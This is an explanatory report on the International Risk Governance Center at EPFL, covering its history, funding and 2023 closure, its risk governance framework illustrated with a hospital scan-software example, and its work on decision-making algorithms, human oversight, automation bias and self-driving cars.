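# The International Risk Governance Center at EPFL and its work on governing AI

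## What was the IRGC, whom did it advise, and why did it close?

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) was a Swiss non-profit foundation that advised governments, international organisations and companies on new and far-reaching risks, most of them connected with technology. It began work in Geneva in 2003 and moved in 2012 to EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, where it operated as the International Risk Governance Center. The Center stopped work on 31 July 2023, according to EPFL's notice on the archived website. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a late and small part of its work, but between 2016 and 2022 the IRGC published on self-driving cars, decision-making algorithms, European AI law and deepfakes, which are video, images, audio or text fabricated or altered with machine learning.

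Risk management is what a single organisation does about the risks under its control, as when a factory inspects its own boilers. Risk governance, as the IRGC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) defines it, is broader and includes all the actors, rules, conventions and processes through which people collect and share information about a risk and decide what to do. For example, carmakers, regulators, insurers, courts and other road users all have a part in deciding whether self-driving cars may use public roads.

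The IRGC concentrated on emerging and systemic risks. An emerging risk is either new or a familiar risk that has become unfamiliar because conditions have changed. The IRGC used "systemic risk" to mean the danger that trouble in one part of an interconnected system spreads until the whole system fails or settles into a different state. Its staff often cited Covid-19, which began as a shock to the health system and went on to hit the economy and then society at large. Machine learning, the technique behind most of the AI the IRGC wrote about, lets a program learn its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

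Most of the available writing on the IRGC comes from the people who ran it. The fullest account is *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its eight authors ran, advised or worked with the organisation. They include Granger Morgan, who chaired its scientific council and later its board, and Marie-Valentine Florin, who directed it for more than a decade. The other main source is the IRGC's own annual reports. Because insiders wrote both sources, their claims about the IRGC's influence call for more caution than their dates and names.

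### From Engelberg to Lausanne

The idea for the IRGC came out of informal talks at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland at the start of the century, where a small group of business, government and academic leaders concluded that many risks were too spread out for anyone simply to "manage" or "control". Charles Kleiber, who headed the Swiss government's secretariat for education and research, pushed hardest for a permanent body, and his secretariat helped create and fund the foundation. Morgan and colleagues think the Swiss base was an advantage because much of the work concerned risks that cross borders, and Switzerland is outside the European Union and has long hosted international organisations.

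José Mariano Gago, Portugal's science minister, was the first chairman of the foundation's board. According to an early IRGC book, the board's other members included the head of risk control at the French power company EDF, the chief executive of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, the director of the Swiss development agency, and Liu Yanhua, China's vice-minister for science and technology. A separate Scientific and Technical Council, led by Morgan, drew up the programme and oversaw the research.

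The IRGC's funding in these years came from the Swiss secretariat and the development agency, the reinsurer Swiss Re, Oliver Wyman, EDF and other energy companies, and the governments of Austria, the United States, China and South Korea, some of which contributed in kind. Several of these funders also had seats on the board. The IRGC always described itself as a neutral platform, which is best read as meaning that many interests took part, including some that funded it.

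The first programme, which the board and the council agreed in 2004, covered nanotechnology, critical infrastructure, and the core concepts of risk governance. The work on concepts lasted longest. The sociologist Ortwin Renn led the development of its 2005 risk governance framework, a general procedure for handling a risk.

After almost ten years, the Swiss secretariat reviewed what the IRGC was adding and proposed that one of the country's federal technical universities or research institutes take it in, so that Swiss research and teaching would benefit more from it. Zurich and Lausanne were the candidates. EPFL offered to create a centre, the staff moved in June 2012, and EPFL provided most of the funding from then on. The IRGC's own timeline dates the formal founding of the Center to 2016.

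Two bodies now shared the abbreviation IRGC. The foundation survived, with its own board and a guiding role. The Center employed the staff and did the work, under Florin as executive director and, in its last years, an academic director from the EPFL faculty. The IRGC's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) names six people on the Center's team, and by the end of 2022 three were left.

The academic director was James Larus, dean of EPFL's school of computer and communication sciences and a former Microsoft researcher. He had worked with the IRGC since arriving in Lausanne, and in the 2019 annual report he half-jokingly took the blame for shifting some of its attention to computer security and AI. His influence may explain why the IRGC, which had its roots in nuclear power, insurance and chemicals, started writing about algorithms.

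### Workshops, reports and opinion pieces

A project usually began with advisers discussing whether the topic was worth taking up. The staff then held an expert workshop with researchers, officials and people from industry, and wrote up the results for informed non-specialists. In 2021, for example, the IRGC held a workshop on space debris in May, published a report on the state of the problem in June, and published a shorter brief on policy options in November.

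Some workshops were more like surveys of experts. In November 2013 the IRGC and two partners gathered representatives of 40 reactor vendors, utilities, regulators, universities and laboratories to discuss small nuclear reactors. Between presentations the participants filled in detailed workbooks, recording how easily each of six designs might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The organisers published the results in a scientific journal.

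The IRGC published some texts on controversial subjects as signed opinion pieces. A paper written for it in 2010 argued that the world should research cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight before some country tried it alone. The board was uneasy about issuing this as the organisation's own position, so the paper came out under its writers' names. The IRGC later did the same with texts on small reactors (2015) and on sharing cybersecurity information (2016). From 2020 it also ran *Spotlight on risk*, a series of short signed articles that included two of its AI texts.

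Its output on AI was as follows:

- June 2016: a background paper on autonomous cars
- 2018: a workshop report on decision-making algorithms
- 2019: a policy brief on deepfakes
- May 2020: a working paper on AI governance around the world and in the EU
- December 2020: the proceedings of a November conference on the "governance of and by digital technology"
- March 2021: a report on governance and digital technologies
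- May 2021: an article on deepfakes
- 28 February 2022: nine recommendations for governing AI systems

Four of these eight grew out of Trigger, an EU-funded research project on Europe's role in global governance. Both this grant and a dean therefore contributed to the IRGC's attention to AI.

AI was a small share of the IRGC's work. The two tables of publications in Morgan and colleagues list 71 different titles, four of them about AI: the paper on cars, the algorithm report, the deepfake brief and the conference proceedings. Thirteen are about energy. The tables omit short articles and papers for EU projects, but this affects climate and space as well as AI, so a fuller count would probably not change AI's share much. The retrospective uses six case histories to represent twenty years of work. One is about self-driving cars, while algorithms and deepfakes are mentioned in a list of other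 topics.

### Who listened

The IRGC wrote mainly for policy advisers at the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates policy), the EU institutions and national agencies. Insurers were also involved, and Swiss Re's research arm co-organised or hosted several workshops. A quarterly newsletter went to about 4,500 people. A former OECD director called the IRGC "the scout before the caravan", by which he meant that it identified issues early and left others to write the rules.

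The best evidence of the IRGC's influence is its report on climate engineering. According to the IRGC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), the Swiss environment office commissioned the report and later drew on it when analysing whether techniques for removing carbon dioxide could help meet the country's 2050 goals. The IRGC also had influence in China through Liu Yanhua, who supported academic risk analysis while he was both a vice-minister and a member of the IRGC's board. He later applied the IRGC's approach to climate risks as chairman of China's expert committee on climate change.

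Many official documents cite the IRGC, usually for its framework. The Dutch public health institute included the framework in its toolkit. The World Health Organization used it in guidance on testing sterile insects as a way to control disease-carrying mosquitoes, and the European Food Safety Authority used it in a report on communicating risk. The Swiss finance department cited the IRGC's work on failures of risk governance in its 2021 manual for federal risk managers. A US military manual on risk analysis, issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cites the 2005 paper behind the framework.

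The clearest example for AI is much weaker. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, cited the deepfake brief in a short explainer on deepfakes. The UN's disarmament research institute and the telecoms company Swisscom invited Florin to speak about deepfakes in 2021. These are signs that people in a position to use the work had read it, but not that it changed any of their decisions.

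Academic citations also suggest that scholars mostly wanted the IRGC's general method. Google Scholar recorded 214 publications citing the IRGC in 2019, 237 in 2020 and a little over 260 in 2021. The two main texts on the framework together received 117 citations in 2021. The annual reports include the algorithm report among the remaining citations but give no separate figure for it.

The IRGC's leaders were fairly candid about its influence. Morgan and colleagues maintain that the center influenced research and policy, but concede that going beyond anecdotes to measure the effect "has been difficult". The 2019 annual report admits this too, but argues that invitations from international bodies show a reputation that citations don't capture. That may be right, but invitations are also anecdotal evidence. In a December 2021 survey, the IRGC's contacts gave it plenty of praise but made one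 pointed request, for more specific recommendations that people could act on. The staff replied that this was hard to do for such a mixed audience.

### Why it closed

Larus, the IRGC's academic director, opened its 2021 annual report by asking why a university of scientists and engineers should support a centre that did not directly advance its professors' research. He answered that universities owe society help in using what they know, and that the failures of communication between scientists and governments during Covid-19 showed how badly society needed that help. His answer is reasonable, but his need to open the report with the question suggests that the centre was not very secure.

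According to Morgan and colleagues, the IRGC's main problem was money. It was an academic unit that worked like a think tank, and it addressed the whole world from a Swiss campus, which made it hard to find funding beyond what EPFL gave. They do not explain why, but research funders probably prefer to pay for research, and a national ministry has little reason to pay for advice to everyone else. They also report that the IRGC had trouble getting invited to advise at the national level, where many regulations originate, which must have lost it clients as well as influence.

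On its timeline, the IRGC gives another reason, the retirement of its managing director. The two explanations are compatible. The Center had a staff of three and had kept the same director for over ten years, so the director's retirement would end it unless someone was willing to pay for a successor.

The original plan seems to have been to close only the Center. In April 2023, Florin wrote in the foreword to the IRGC's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) that the Center would close in July and its activities would return to the foundation, which would "probably" be in touch with readers. She also asked whether the IRGC had done all it could and whether its job was done. She listed generative AI among her remaining worries and wondered whether the draft European and American rules were already falling behind it. The foundation's leaders looked into a merger with other Swiss organisations but found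 no workable way to continue, and before the end of the year they decided to wind up the foundation. ETH Zurich, EPFL's sister university, has since closed its risk centre too, so the IRGC was perhaps not responsible for all of its difficulties.

The remaining assets went to the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a federal research institute whose laboratory for energy systems took on keeping the publications available and using the money for a study of risks in the energy transition. In October 2024, PSI hosted a last workshop near Zurich for former participants. On the study's project page, *Energy Transition Risk (IRGC)*, PSI promised details "during 2026", but at the end of November 2026 the study's entry in PSI's project list was still a single sentence about energy, with nothing about AI. The IRGC's AI reports remain online, on an EPFL website that nobody updates and in the foundation's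 own archive.

The Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), an international group of more than 50 risk specialists, may take over some of the IRGC's networking. Murphy, in *ASRA celebrates one year anniversary and official launch*, includes AI among the interconnected risks that ASRA wants governments to consider together. In June 2025 ASRA (2025) presented a trial version of STEER, a tool that takes officials through questions about systemic risks, starting with food systems. The full version followed on 14 October, and ASRA reported more than 250 early adopters in *New STEER framework to help Governments upgrade National Risk Registers* (2025). Morgan and colleagues say that ASRA builds on the IRGC's work but that it is too early to tell how much of the old network it can replace. They think nobody has yet taken over the IRGC's role as a neutral international host for discussions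 of technological risk, but say a younger generation may revive it.

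## How did its method for governing risk work?

The IRGC's method was the risk governance framework that Ortwin Renn's team published as a White Paper in 2005. It was meant for any risk, from food additives to nuclear power, and according to Morgan and colleagues it became the foundation for much of the IRGC's later work. The IRGC (2017) published a shorter, revised version with newer examples. The framework has four stages: pre-assessment, appraisal, characterisation and evaluation, and management. Communication is part of every stage.

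To illustrate the stages, suppose a hospital is considering software that marks possible lung tumours in chest scans for a doctor to check. The example and its figures are illustrative and do not come from the IRGC.

### From framing to monitoring

Pre-assessment defines the problem before anyone tries to measure it. People who agree that something is risky often disagree about what the risk is. *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008, a reprint of the 2005 text) gives the example of food, where shoppers may worry about artificial additives while manufacturers worry about germs that multiply when shoppers store food badly. At the hospital, doctors may care most about missed tumours, managers about waiting times and patients about privacy. If the hospital treats the purchase only as a question of accuracy, nobody will ask whether junior doctors will stop learning to read scans. The staff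 also have to find out which laws apply and agree on conventions, such as whether a false alarm counts as harm.

Appraisal comes next, and half of it is ordinary scientific risk assessment. Experts identify what could cause harm, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, then estimate how likely and severe the harm is. Suppose the hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show a tumour. Its doctors now find 80 of the tumours and raise 300 false alarms. The vendor's trials suggest that doctors using the software would find 88 and raise 500 false alarms. Each false alarm means a second scan and sometimes a biopsy, which has its own dangers. The assessors would also want to know whether the patients in the trials resembled the hospital's, and how tired doctors working at night respond when the software marks nothing.

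The other half of appraisal is concern assessment, which the IRGC considered a key feature of its approach. Social scientists use surveys, focus groups and hearings to learn what people associate with a risk and whether they are likely to protest. Renn argues that everyone has the same right to say what matters, but that measuring how far a technology threatens those things is a job for people with the relevant evidence and skill. He rejects both the view that experts should simply correct the public's mistakes and the view that their estimates deserve no special standing. For example, no statistician can overrule patients who object to software reading their scans without their knowledge, but if those patients believe the software makes doctors miss more tumours, trial data can show that they are wrong.

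The IRGC credits this combination with saving the North Sea herring. The fishery collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that stocks were low. When the signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, drawing on knowledge of the fish and involving the fishermen who would lose income. By 2003 the stock had recovered without the fishery being closed. It is unclear from this case how much of the success was due to consulting the fishermen and how much to the quotas.

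In characterisation, experts sum up the evidence. In evaluation, the people responsible for the decision weigh it against social values and put the risk in one of three classes. A risk is acceptable if nobody needs to reduce it, tolerable if its benefits justify it provided someone reduces it, and intolerable if no safeguard would be enough. The hospital's figures come to 25 extra false alarms for every extra tumour found. More data would make that ratio more precise but would not settle whether finding the extra tumours justifies the false alarms. The hospital might reasonably call the risk tolerable.

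Even the IRGC had trouble keeping these classes apart. In 2017 its example of an acceptable risk was the internet of things (cars, medical devices and buildings connected to networks), because users put up with the dangers for the sake of convenience. But in the same passage it warned that people had come to depend on these devices faster than anyone had learned to secure them. That risk needs reducing, so by the IRGC's own definition it is tolerable at best.

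Management mostly concerns tolerable risks. An organisation can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it or knowingly keep it. The hospital could reject the software, have a second doctor review cases where the first disagrees with it, make the vendor liable for certain errors, or accept the false alarms. Renn's criteria for choosing include effectiveness, cost, side effects, fairness and public acceptance. The organisation then monitors the results. If the doctors find 81 tumours in the first year instead of the promised 88, the hospital should reopen its assessment.

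The IRGC wanted different people to be responsible for appraisal and for management, so that both would be more objective and accountable. At the hospital, one team would measure the software's errors and another would negotiate its price.

Communication has to start early and go in both directions. The IRGC cites the Italian town of L'Aquila as a warning. In 2009, after weeks of small tremors there, seven members of a national commission on major risks met local officials. The scientists explained how uncertain the evidence was, but the authorities told residents to stay calm and said that the scientists did not expect a major earthquake. One struck six days later. A court sentenced the commission's members to prison for manslaughter, and the ruling was overturned only in 2015. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it told patients that their scans were "clear" without adding that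 doctors using the software still miss 12 tumours in every 100.

### Four kinds of risk

The most distinctive part of the framework is that Renn sorts risks by what people know about them rather than by how dangerous they are. Car accidents kill many people, but their causes are familiar and nobody disputes that they are bad, so Renn calls the risk simple. He calls a risk complex when many causes interact and experts struggle to trace their effects, as in a large electricity grid. He calls a risk uncertain when the data are missing or poor, or when chance plays a large part, as with the long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species.

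A risk is ambiguous when people accept the same findings but disagree about what they mean or what to do about them. Renn's example of a disagreement about meaning is a study showing that electromagnetic radiation increases brain activity, which could be a sign of harm or just a bodily response. His example of a disagreement about values is smoking, whose dangers are well established, though some countries leave the choice to smokers and others try to eliminate smoking.

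Each kind of risk has its own strategy, and the circle of participants widens from simple to ambiguous:

| Kind of risk | Strategy | Who takes part | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine measures such as laws, technical standards and labels | Officials, industry experts and people directly affected | How to apply known remedies |
| Complex | Gather the best evidence; add safety margins and backups | Also outside scientists from competing camps | What the facts are |
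| Uncertain | Take small, reversible steps; prepare for surprises | Also the main groups with a stake | How much uncertainty to accept in return for the benefit |
| Ambiguous | Seek agreement, or at least tolerance of opposing views | Also the wider public, for example through citizens' juries | Which values count, and whether the dispute is about risk at all |

The hospital's software is complex, uncertain and ambiguous. How it will change doctors' habits is a complex question for specialists. Its accuracy on local patients is uncertain, so the hospital has reason to start in one department, have doctors record their own reading before seeing the software's, and keep the option of switching it off. It is ambiguous whether finding one tumour is worth 25 false alarms, so patients should have a say. The IRGC acknowledges that most risks combine these characteristics and recommends choosing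 the participants according to the dominant one.

Renn proposes that a screening board of risk assessors, managers and important stakeholders classify each risk at the start and reclassify it as evidence comes in. He suggests that if the board can't agree, the only achievable compromise may be to plan for the worst case, with close monitoring and a way to withdraw the technology.

### What the IRGC added later

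The framework describes how governance should work, and in 2009 the IRGC published a catalogue of risk governance deficits to help organisations work out why it so often fails. In a concept note for the project, the IRGC (2008) listed ten weaknesses in how people understand risks and thirteen in how they manage them. For example, British officials assured the public that beef was safe during the "mad cow disease" epidemic and played down scientists' uncertainty about whether people could catch it. Governments were slow to act on asbestos partly because the compensation costs lay far in the future. When the SARS virus reached Toronto, responsibility was so scattered that the response became disorganised.

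Scattered responsibility is also the deficit the hospital should worry about most. When a doctor using the software misses a tumour, the vendor can blame the scanner, the doctor can blame the software and the hospital can blame the doctor. The IRGC's 2017 summary lists deficits for each stage of the framework, and it includes "inappropriate use" of AI as a fault in both assessing and managing risks.

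IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) are for emerging risks, which nobody can yet estimate with confidence. They have five steps:

1. Make sense of the present and explore the future.
2. Develop scenarios.
3. Generate options and choose a strategy.
4. Carry it out.
5. Review both the risk and the decisions.

The method uses scenarios because a single forecast is a poor guide even when the probabilities are known. Suppose the future depends on five turning points in a row, and the more likely outcome at each has a probability of 0.8. The most likely path through all five then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so an organisation that prepares only for that path will be unprepared about two times in three.

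The IRGC offers six responses to a risk: act on its causes, take precautions, reduce vulnerability, change how much risk the organisation is willing to bear, use conventional risk management, or do nothing. A "conductor" coordinates the people involved, with top management's support. The aim is to make the risk familiar enough to handle routinely or to take it off the watch list. The IRGC's example of failure is Kodak, whose engineers had developed digital photography by the 1970s. Its managers stayed with film despite internal warnings, and the company went bankrupt in 2012.

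IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) turn from the single organisation to the system around it. (The EU's AI Act later gave "systemic risk" a different meaning.) The seven steps are:

1. Explore the system and the organisation's place in it.
2. Develop scenarios.
3. Set goals and decide how much risk is tolerable.
4. Work out strategies with others.
5. Deal with unexpected barriers and sudden shifts.
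6. Decide, test and carry out the strategies.
7. Monitor, learn and adapt.

The coordinator is now called a "navigator" and has a harder job, because responsibility for the system is split among everyone involved and nobody has the authority to act on all of it. Each participant also gains in the short run by letting others pay for safety. The IRGC cites shrimp farmers in Southeast Asia who cleared mangrove forests. Their farms were profitable, but the 2004 tsunami did more damage on the coasts that had lost their trees. In the hospital example, the systemic danger is that a whole region buys the same software. A faulty update could then cause many false alarms in every scanning department in the same week and delay other patients, and no single hospital could prevent it.

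Planned adaptive regulation brings this kind of learning into law. The regulator schedules reviews of a rule from the start, monitors how well the rule works, funds research into open questions and revises the rule based on the results. The IRGC admits that these steps rarely all occur together. Its examples include American air-quality standards, Dutch flood management and the European Medicines Agency's adaptive licensing of new drugs.

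The IRGC's short account leaves out the drawbacks, which can be large. For software like the hospital's, somebody would have to follow patients for years to find out which "clear" scans had missed a tumour, and somebody independent of the vendors would have to check the work. Changing rules can also be expensive. A vendor that expects new requirements in two years may put off investing, and a hospital may buy a system that it soon has to replace. Each review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. Regulators can reduce these problems by announcing in advance when they will review a rule and what sort of evidence would lead them to change it.

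Adaptive rules also work best where mistakes can be undone. A hospital can switch off its software, but it may be much harder to recall a gene drive, a technique for spreading a gene through a wild population. The IRGC also recommends adaptive rules for gene drives, but most of the learning would have to happen before release.

### What the critics said

Criticism began early, and the IRGC published some of it. In *Global Risk Governance* (2008), Renn and Walker printed four critical reviews alongside the White Paper, followed by seven case studies and their own reply. Ragnar Löfstedt and Marjolein van Asselt wanted the framework simplified, positioned more clearly and partly rethought. Eugene Rosa examined its definition of risk, its coherence, its treatment of uncertainty and its political implications. Löfstedt and another reviewer, Warner North, sat on the IRGC's scientific council, whose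 members wrote or co-wrote five of the seven case studies.

Renn and Walker accepted that the evaluation stage needed to be simpler, but the framework as a whole remained fairly complex. The 2017 summary still contains about fifty questions for users to answer, which may suit a government department but is a lot for a hospital buying one piece of software.

The case studies are weak evidence that the method works. They cover subjects as different as genetically modified crops, a Japanese river barrage and listeria in soft cheese, so they show that the framework can describe almost any risk. But describing a past decision in the framework's terms can't show that using the framework at the time would have led to a better decision. The IRGC's claim that a pre-assessment would have revealed American mortgage lending as a systemic risk has the same weakness, because the IRGC made it after the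 crash.

Van Asselt raised a more serious objection to the categories in 2005, arguing that Renn tied each kind of risk too rigidly to one form of discussion. Renn replied that the scheme describes ideal cases and gives general orientation, and that nobody should treat it as a strict recipe. That is a fair answer, but it makes the scheme somewhat less useful. Renn himself says that uncertainty often comes from complexity that experts have failed to resolve, and that both make ambiguity more likely. If the kinds overlap and most risks are mixtures, choosing the "dominant" characteristic is a matter of judgement.

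That judgement matters because the label determines who takes part. If the hospital calls its software complex, it needs only experts, but if it calls the software ambiguous, it has to bring in patients and the public. A vendor therefore has a reason to argue for "complex" and a patients' group for "ambiguous". Renn's screening board is meant to handle such disputes, but somebody has to choose its members too. Van Asselt, the critic, and Renn, the designer, later wrote *Risk governance* together, in which they asked whether the whole idea was a major change or "just a new fashion".

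Boholm, Corvellec and Karlsson argued in 2012 that the framework was "idealistic" and took decisions out of context, because it overlooked the everyday processes through which organisations manage risk. Renn had anticipated part of this criticism. The White Paper describes four styles of government, from open contests between rival interests to deals made in private, and Renn warns that some participants may benefit if a consultation collapses. In 2012 he and Andreas Klinke revised the model to make it more adaptive, with more room for learning from experience.

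Renn acknowledges, though, that the White Paper assumes institutions are able to do what each stage requires, which he calls "an ideal picture", and he writes that the IRGC "cannot provide guidance on how to govern risk debates". This matters in a case like the hospital's, where the director may have promised the board a purchase before any assessment began. The IRGC's questions for the evaluation stage rightly include whether anyone is committed to a particular outcome, but the framework gives the staff no way to make the director answer.

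## What did it say about algorithms that make decisions?

The IRGC's fullest work on AI came out of a workshop at the Swiss Re Institute, near Zurich, on 9 and 10 July 2018. About thirty researchers, officials, insurers and people from industry discussed software that makes or recommends decisions, for example on loans, bail or medical treatment. IRGC staff set out the results in *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018).

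A workshop report can show which problems a group of informed people thought important, but not how common those problems are. The IRGC collected no data of its own. It took its examples from the press and academic articles, and didn't record how many participants agreed with each point. The report's conclusions also depend on who attended. Of the 34 people the IRGC thanked for attending, nine worked for insurers, including five for Swiss Re, which helped pay for the meeting. One came from a privacy group, and nobody came from a group representing defendants, patients or benefit claimants.

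### Why algorithms that learn

For decades, software has made decisions mostly by fixed rules that anyone can read, such as refusing any loan above four times the applicant's income. The IRGC was more concerned with programs that use machine learning to make decisions, which it called decision-making learning algorithms (DMLAs). Their behaviour depends on the data and the learning method, so even their developers may not know how they will treat an unusual case.

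The participants worried that nobody yet knew how to test such programs properly. If a developer trains a program in the laboratory and releases a fixed version, a regulator can test that version and license it. But if the program goes on learning in use, the test results may soon be out of date. In 2018 this was mostly a worry about the future, because few organisations apart from the big technology companies and some governments used DMLAs.

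The IRGC thought the risks varied too much from one use to another for a single treatment, and it traced the variation to four things:

- **Method:** what data the algorithm learns from, and under whose guidance
- **Human control:** whether a person can catch and correct a mistake
- **Field of use:** which laws, standards and memories of past failures already exist there
- **Purpose:** who benefits, who bears the risk and who might misuse the software

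The field in which an algorithm is used later became central to the IRGC's advice on European AI law. In 2018 the IRGC mostly raised questions about this without answering them, such as whether a learning algorithm in an aircraft should be as reliable as existing flight systems. Purpose matters because even an accurate program can do harm. The IRGC gave the example of China's experiments with ranking citizens, where better data could tighten political control.

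### Fewer errors, but worse ones

An algorithm can make fewer mistakes than people but more serious ones. In one of the IRGC's examples, a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die learned that patients with asthma were more likely to survive. This was true, but only because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have discharged some of the people who most needed care, a mistake few doctors would make.

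The IRGC advised developers to plan for failure by setting limits that the software cannot cross and, where possible, proving mathematically that it cannot cross them. It also suggested, only as a hypothesis, that people might forgive a human decision-maker they could empathise with, yet reject a more accurate algorithm after one obvious error. It thought public benchmarks and certificates might help build trust. It gave the example of lifts without operators, which passengers distrusted at first. An emergency stop button, a telephone and a calming recorded voice helped to win them over.

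Even a very low error rate can affect many people. The IRGC took the case of SKYNET, a system proposed to the US National Security Agency for finding terrorist couriers in mobile phone data. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% means that the system wrongly flags 8 people in every 100,000. Over 55 million records, that comes to:

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 people

The IRGC ended the calculation there, but the number of real couriers also matters. If the records include 100 couriers and the system finds half of them, it flags 4,450 people, of whom only about 1 in 90 is a courier. An analyst who spent an hour on each person would need more than two years to check them all, so it matters a great deal how these people are treated in the meantime.

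### Proxies and explanations

A proxy is a piece of information that stands in for another. A lender that deletes ethnic origin from its data may still discriminate by postcode if ethnic groups live in different districts. The office supplier Staples gave online discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. Poorer customers tended to live further away, so they paid more, although the rule was based on distance.

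Deleting the postcode as well doesn't fully solve the problem, because the postcode may also contain information the lender has good reason to use. To check whether other data is acting as a proxy for ethnicity, the lender has to compare its decisions across ethnic groups, which requires the ethnicity data it wanted to exclude. The IRGC asked whether society would accept this and whether the law would have to change, but it didn't answer either question.

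*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained a hiring model and a lending model to predict who would do well. The lending model was right 91.7% of the time with gender and nationality in the data, and 84.5% without them. The hiring model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5%. These figures may be too high, since the researchers kept no separate data for a final test.

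The researchers had first tried to keep both characteristics in the data and correct the models for them, but could not get satisfactory results. Their final models still used income, which can be a proxy for gender. Checking whether it was one would require a record of each person's gender, as the IRGC had said.

The IRGC was more definite about explaining algorithms' decisions. The methods that perform best are often the hardest to explain, so it wanted the balance between performance and explanation to depend on the stakes and on whether the outcome harms the person. If an algorithm works well and improves people's lives, they need an explanation less over time. If it does someone serious harm, its operator should accept worse performance in return for an explanation. An applicant refused a loan might want to know what single change would have changed the answer, and publishing the program's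 code would not help with that. The participants also warned that operators could invent a plausible explanation afterwards, and that explanations could help people cheat the system.

The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the same algorithm often helps some people and harms others. A program that reads scans may benefit most patients and miss one patient's tumour. That patient is owed an explanation, but the hospital will already have chosen the software.

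### In, on and off the loop

European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may avoid the restriction by adding a person, so it matters whether that person has any control. The IRGC distinguished three positions. A human in the loop makes the decision after the algorithm stops and hands it over. A human on the loop supervises and can step in. A human off the loop cannot take control back, either because the designers left no way to do so or because the decision is irreversible, like launching a nuclear missile.

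The IRGC warned that many supervisors who are supposed to be on the loop are really off it. A trading algorithm can place complex orders worth millions in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to review. Even when there is more time, supervisors may lack the attention, practice or knowledge of the situation to take over suddenly.

The IRGC's main example was a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle at night. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that the car needed to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to make erratic behaviour less likely. Its design put the operator on the loop and relied on them to brake,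 but the system was not designed to alert them. At 60 km/h a car covers about 22 metres in 1.3 seconds, so even an alert at that point would probably have come too late.

The IRGC concluded that the middle levels of driving automation are the hardest to put into practice. At these levels the car does much of the driving, but a person has to watch the road or be ready to take over.

Later evidence supports the warning about supervisors but suggests it was too narrow, because people who make every decision themselves also have trouble correcting an algorithm. In the main part of their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers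 told this last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate. They paid everyone according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, 55% of the time in each case, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Someone choosing at random between two applicants would agree with the AI about half the time, so this rate does not suggest blind obedience. More worryingly, the warning did not change how often people took the advice. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, so people also overrode good advice to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact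 of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The stakes were only a few euros, and choosing between similar applicants is a subtle task. People may be better at catching gross errors. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a discouraging 2023 study in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's advice treat the system as if it were making the decisions on its own.

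Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Naming the bias in a law will not eliminate it, judging by the effect of the warning in the experiment.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make supervision harder still. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve each of an agent's actions, and that people who have to approve many decisions start to rubber-stamp them. It proposes matching supervision to the stakes, with a person approving decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring elsewhere. The proposal is plausible, but it rests on older studies of pilots and judges rather than on tests with agents. Whoever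 does the monitoring also needs a way to tell harmful actions from merely unusual ones.

### Admitting cars before they are perfect

The IRGC had discussed self-driving cars two years before the algorithm workshop. In January 2016, it held a session on them at its London conference on planned adaptive regulation (rules designed to be revised as evidence comes in). That June, it held a separate workshop on the subject in Zurich.

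According to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), Nidhi Kalra of RAND, an American research institute, argued in London that waiting for self-driving cars to be perfect would lead to needless deaths caused by human drivers. Regulators might do best to allow the cars on the road when they were only somewhat safer than people, or arguably even slightly less safe, because driving there would improve them faster.

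As an invented example, suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres. Self-driving cars cause 11 and cover a billion kilometres a year, so allowing them on the road causes one extra death a year. If the experience gained brings in safer cars two years sooner, and these cause only 5 deaths per billion kilometres and cover 20 billion kilometres a year, it saves 200 lives. But if an early crash turns the public against the technology and delays the safer cars by five years, 500 more people die.

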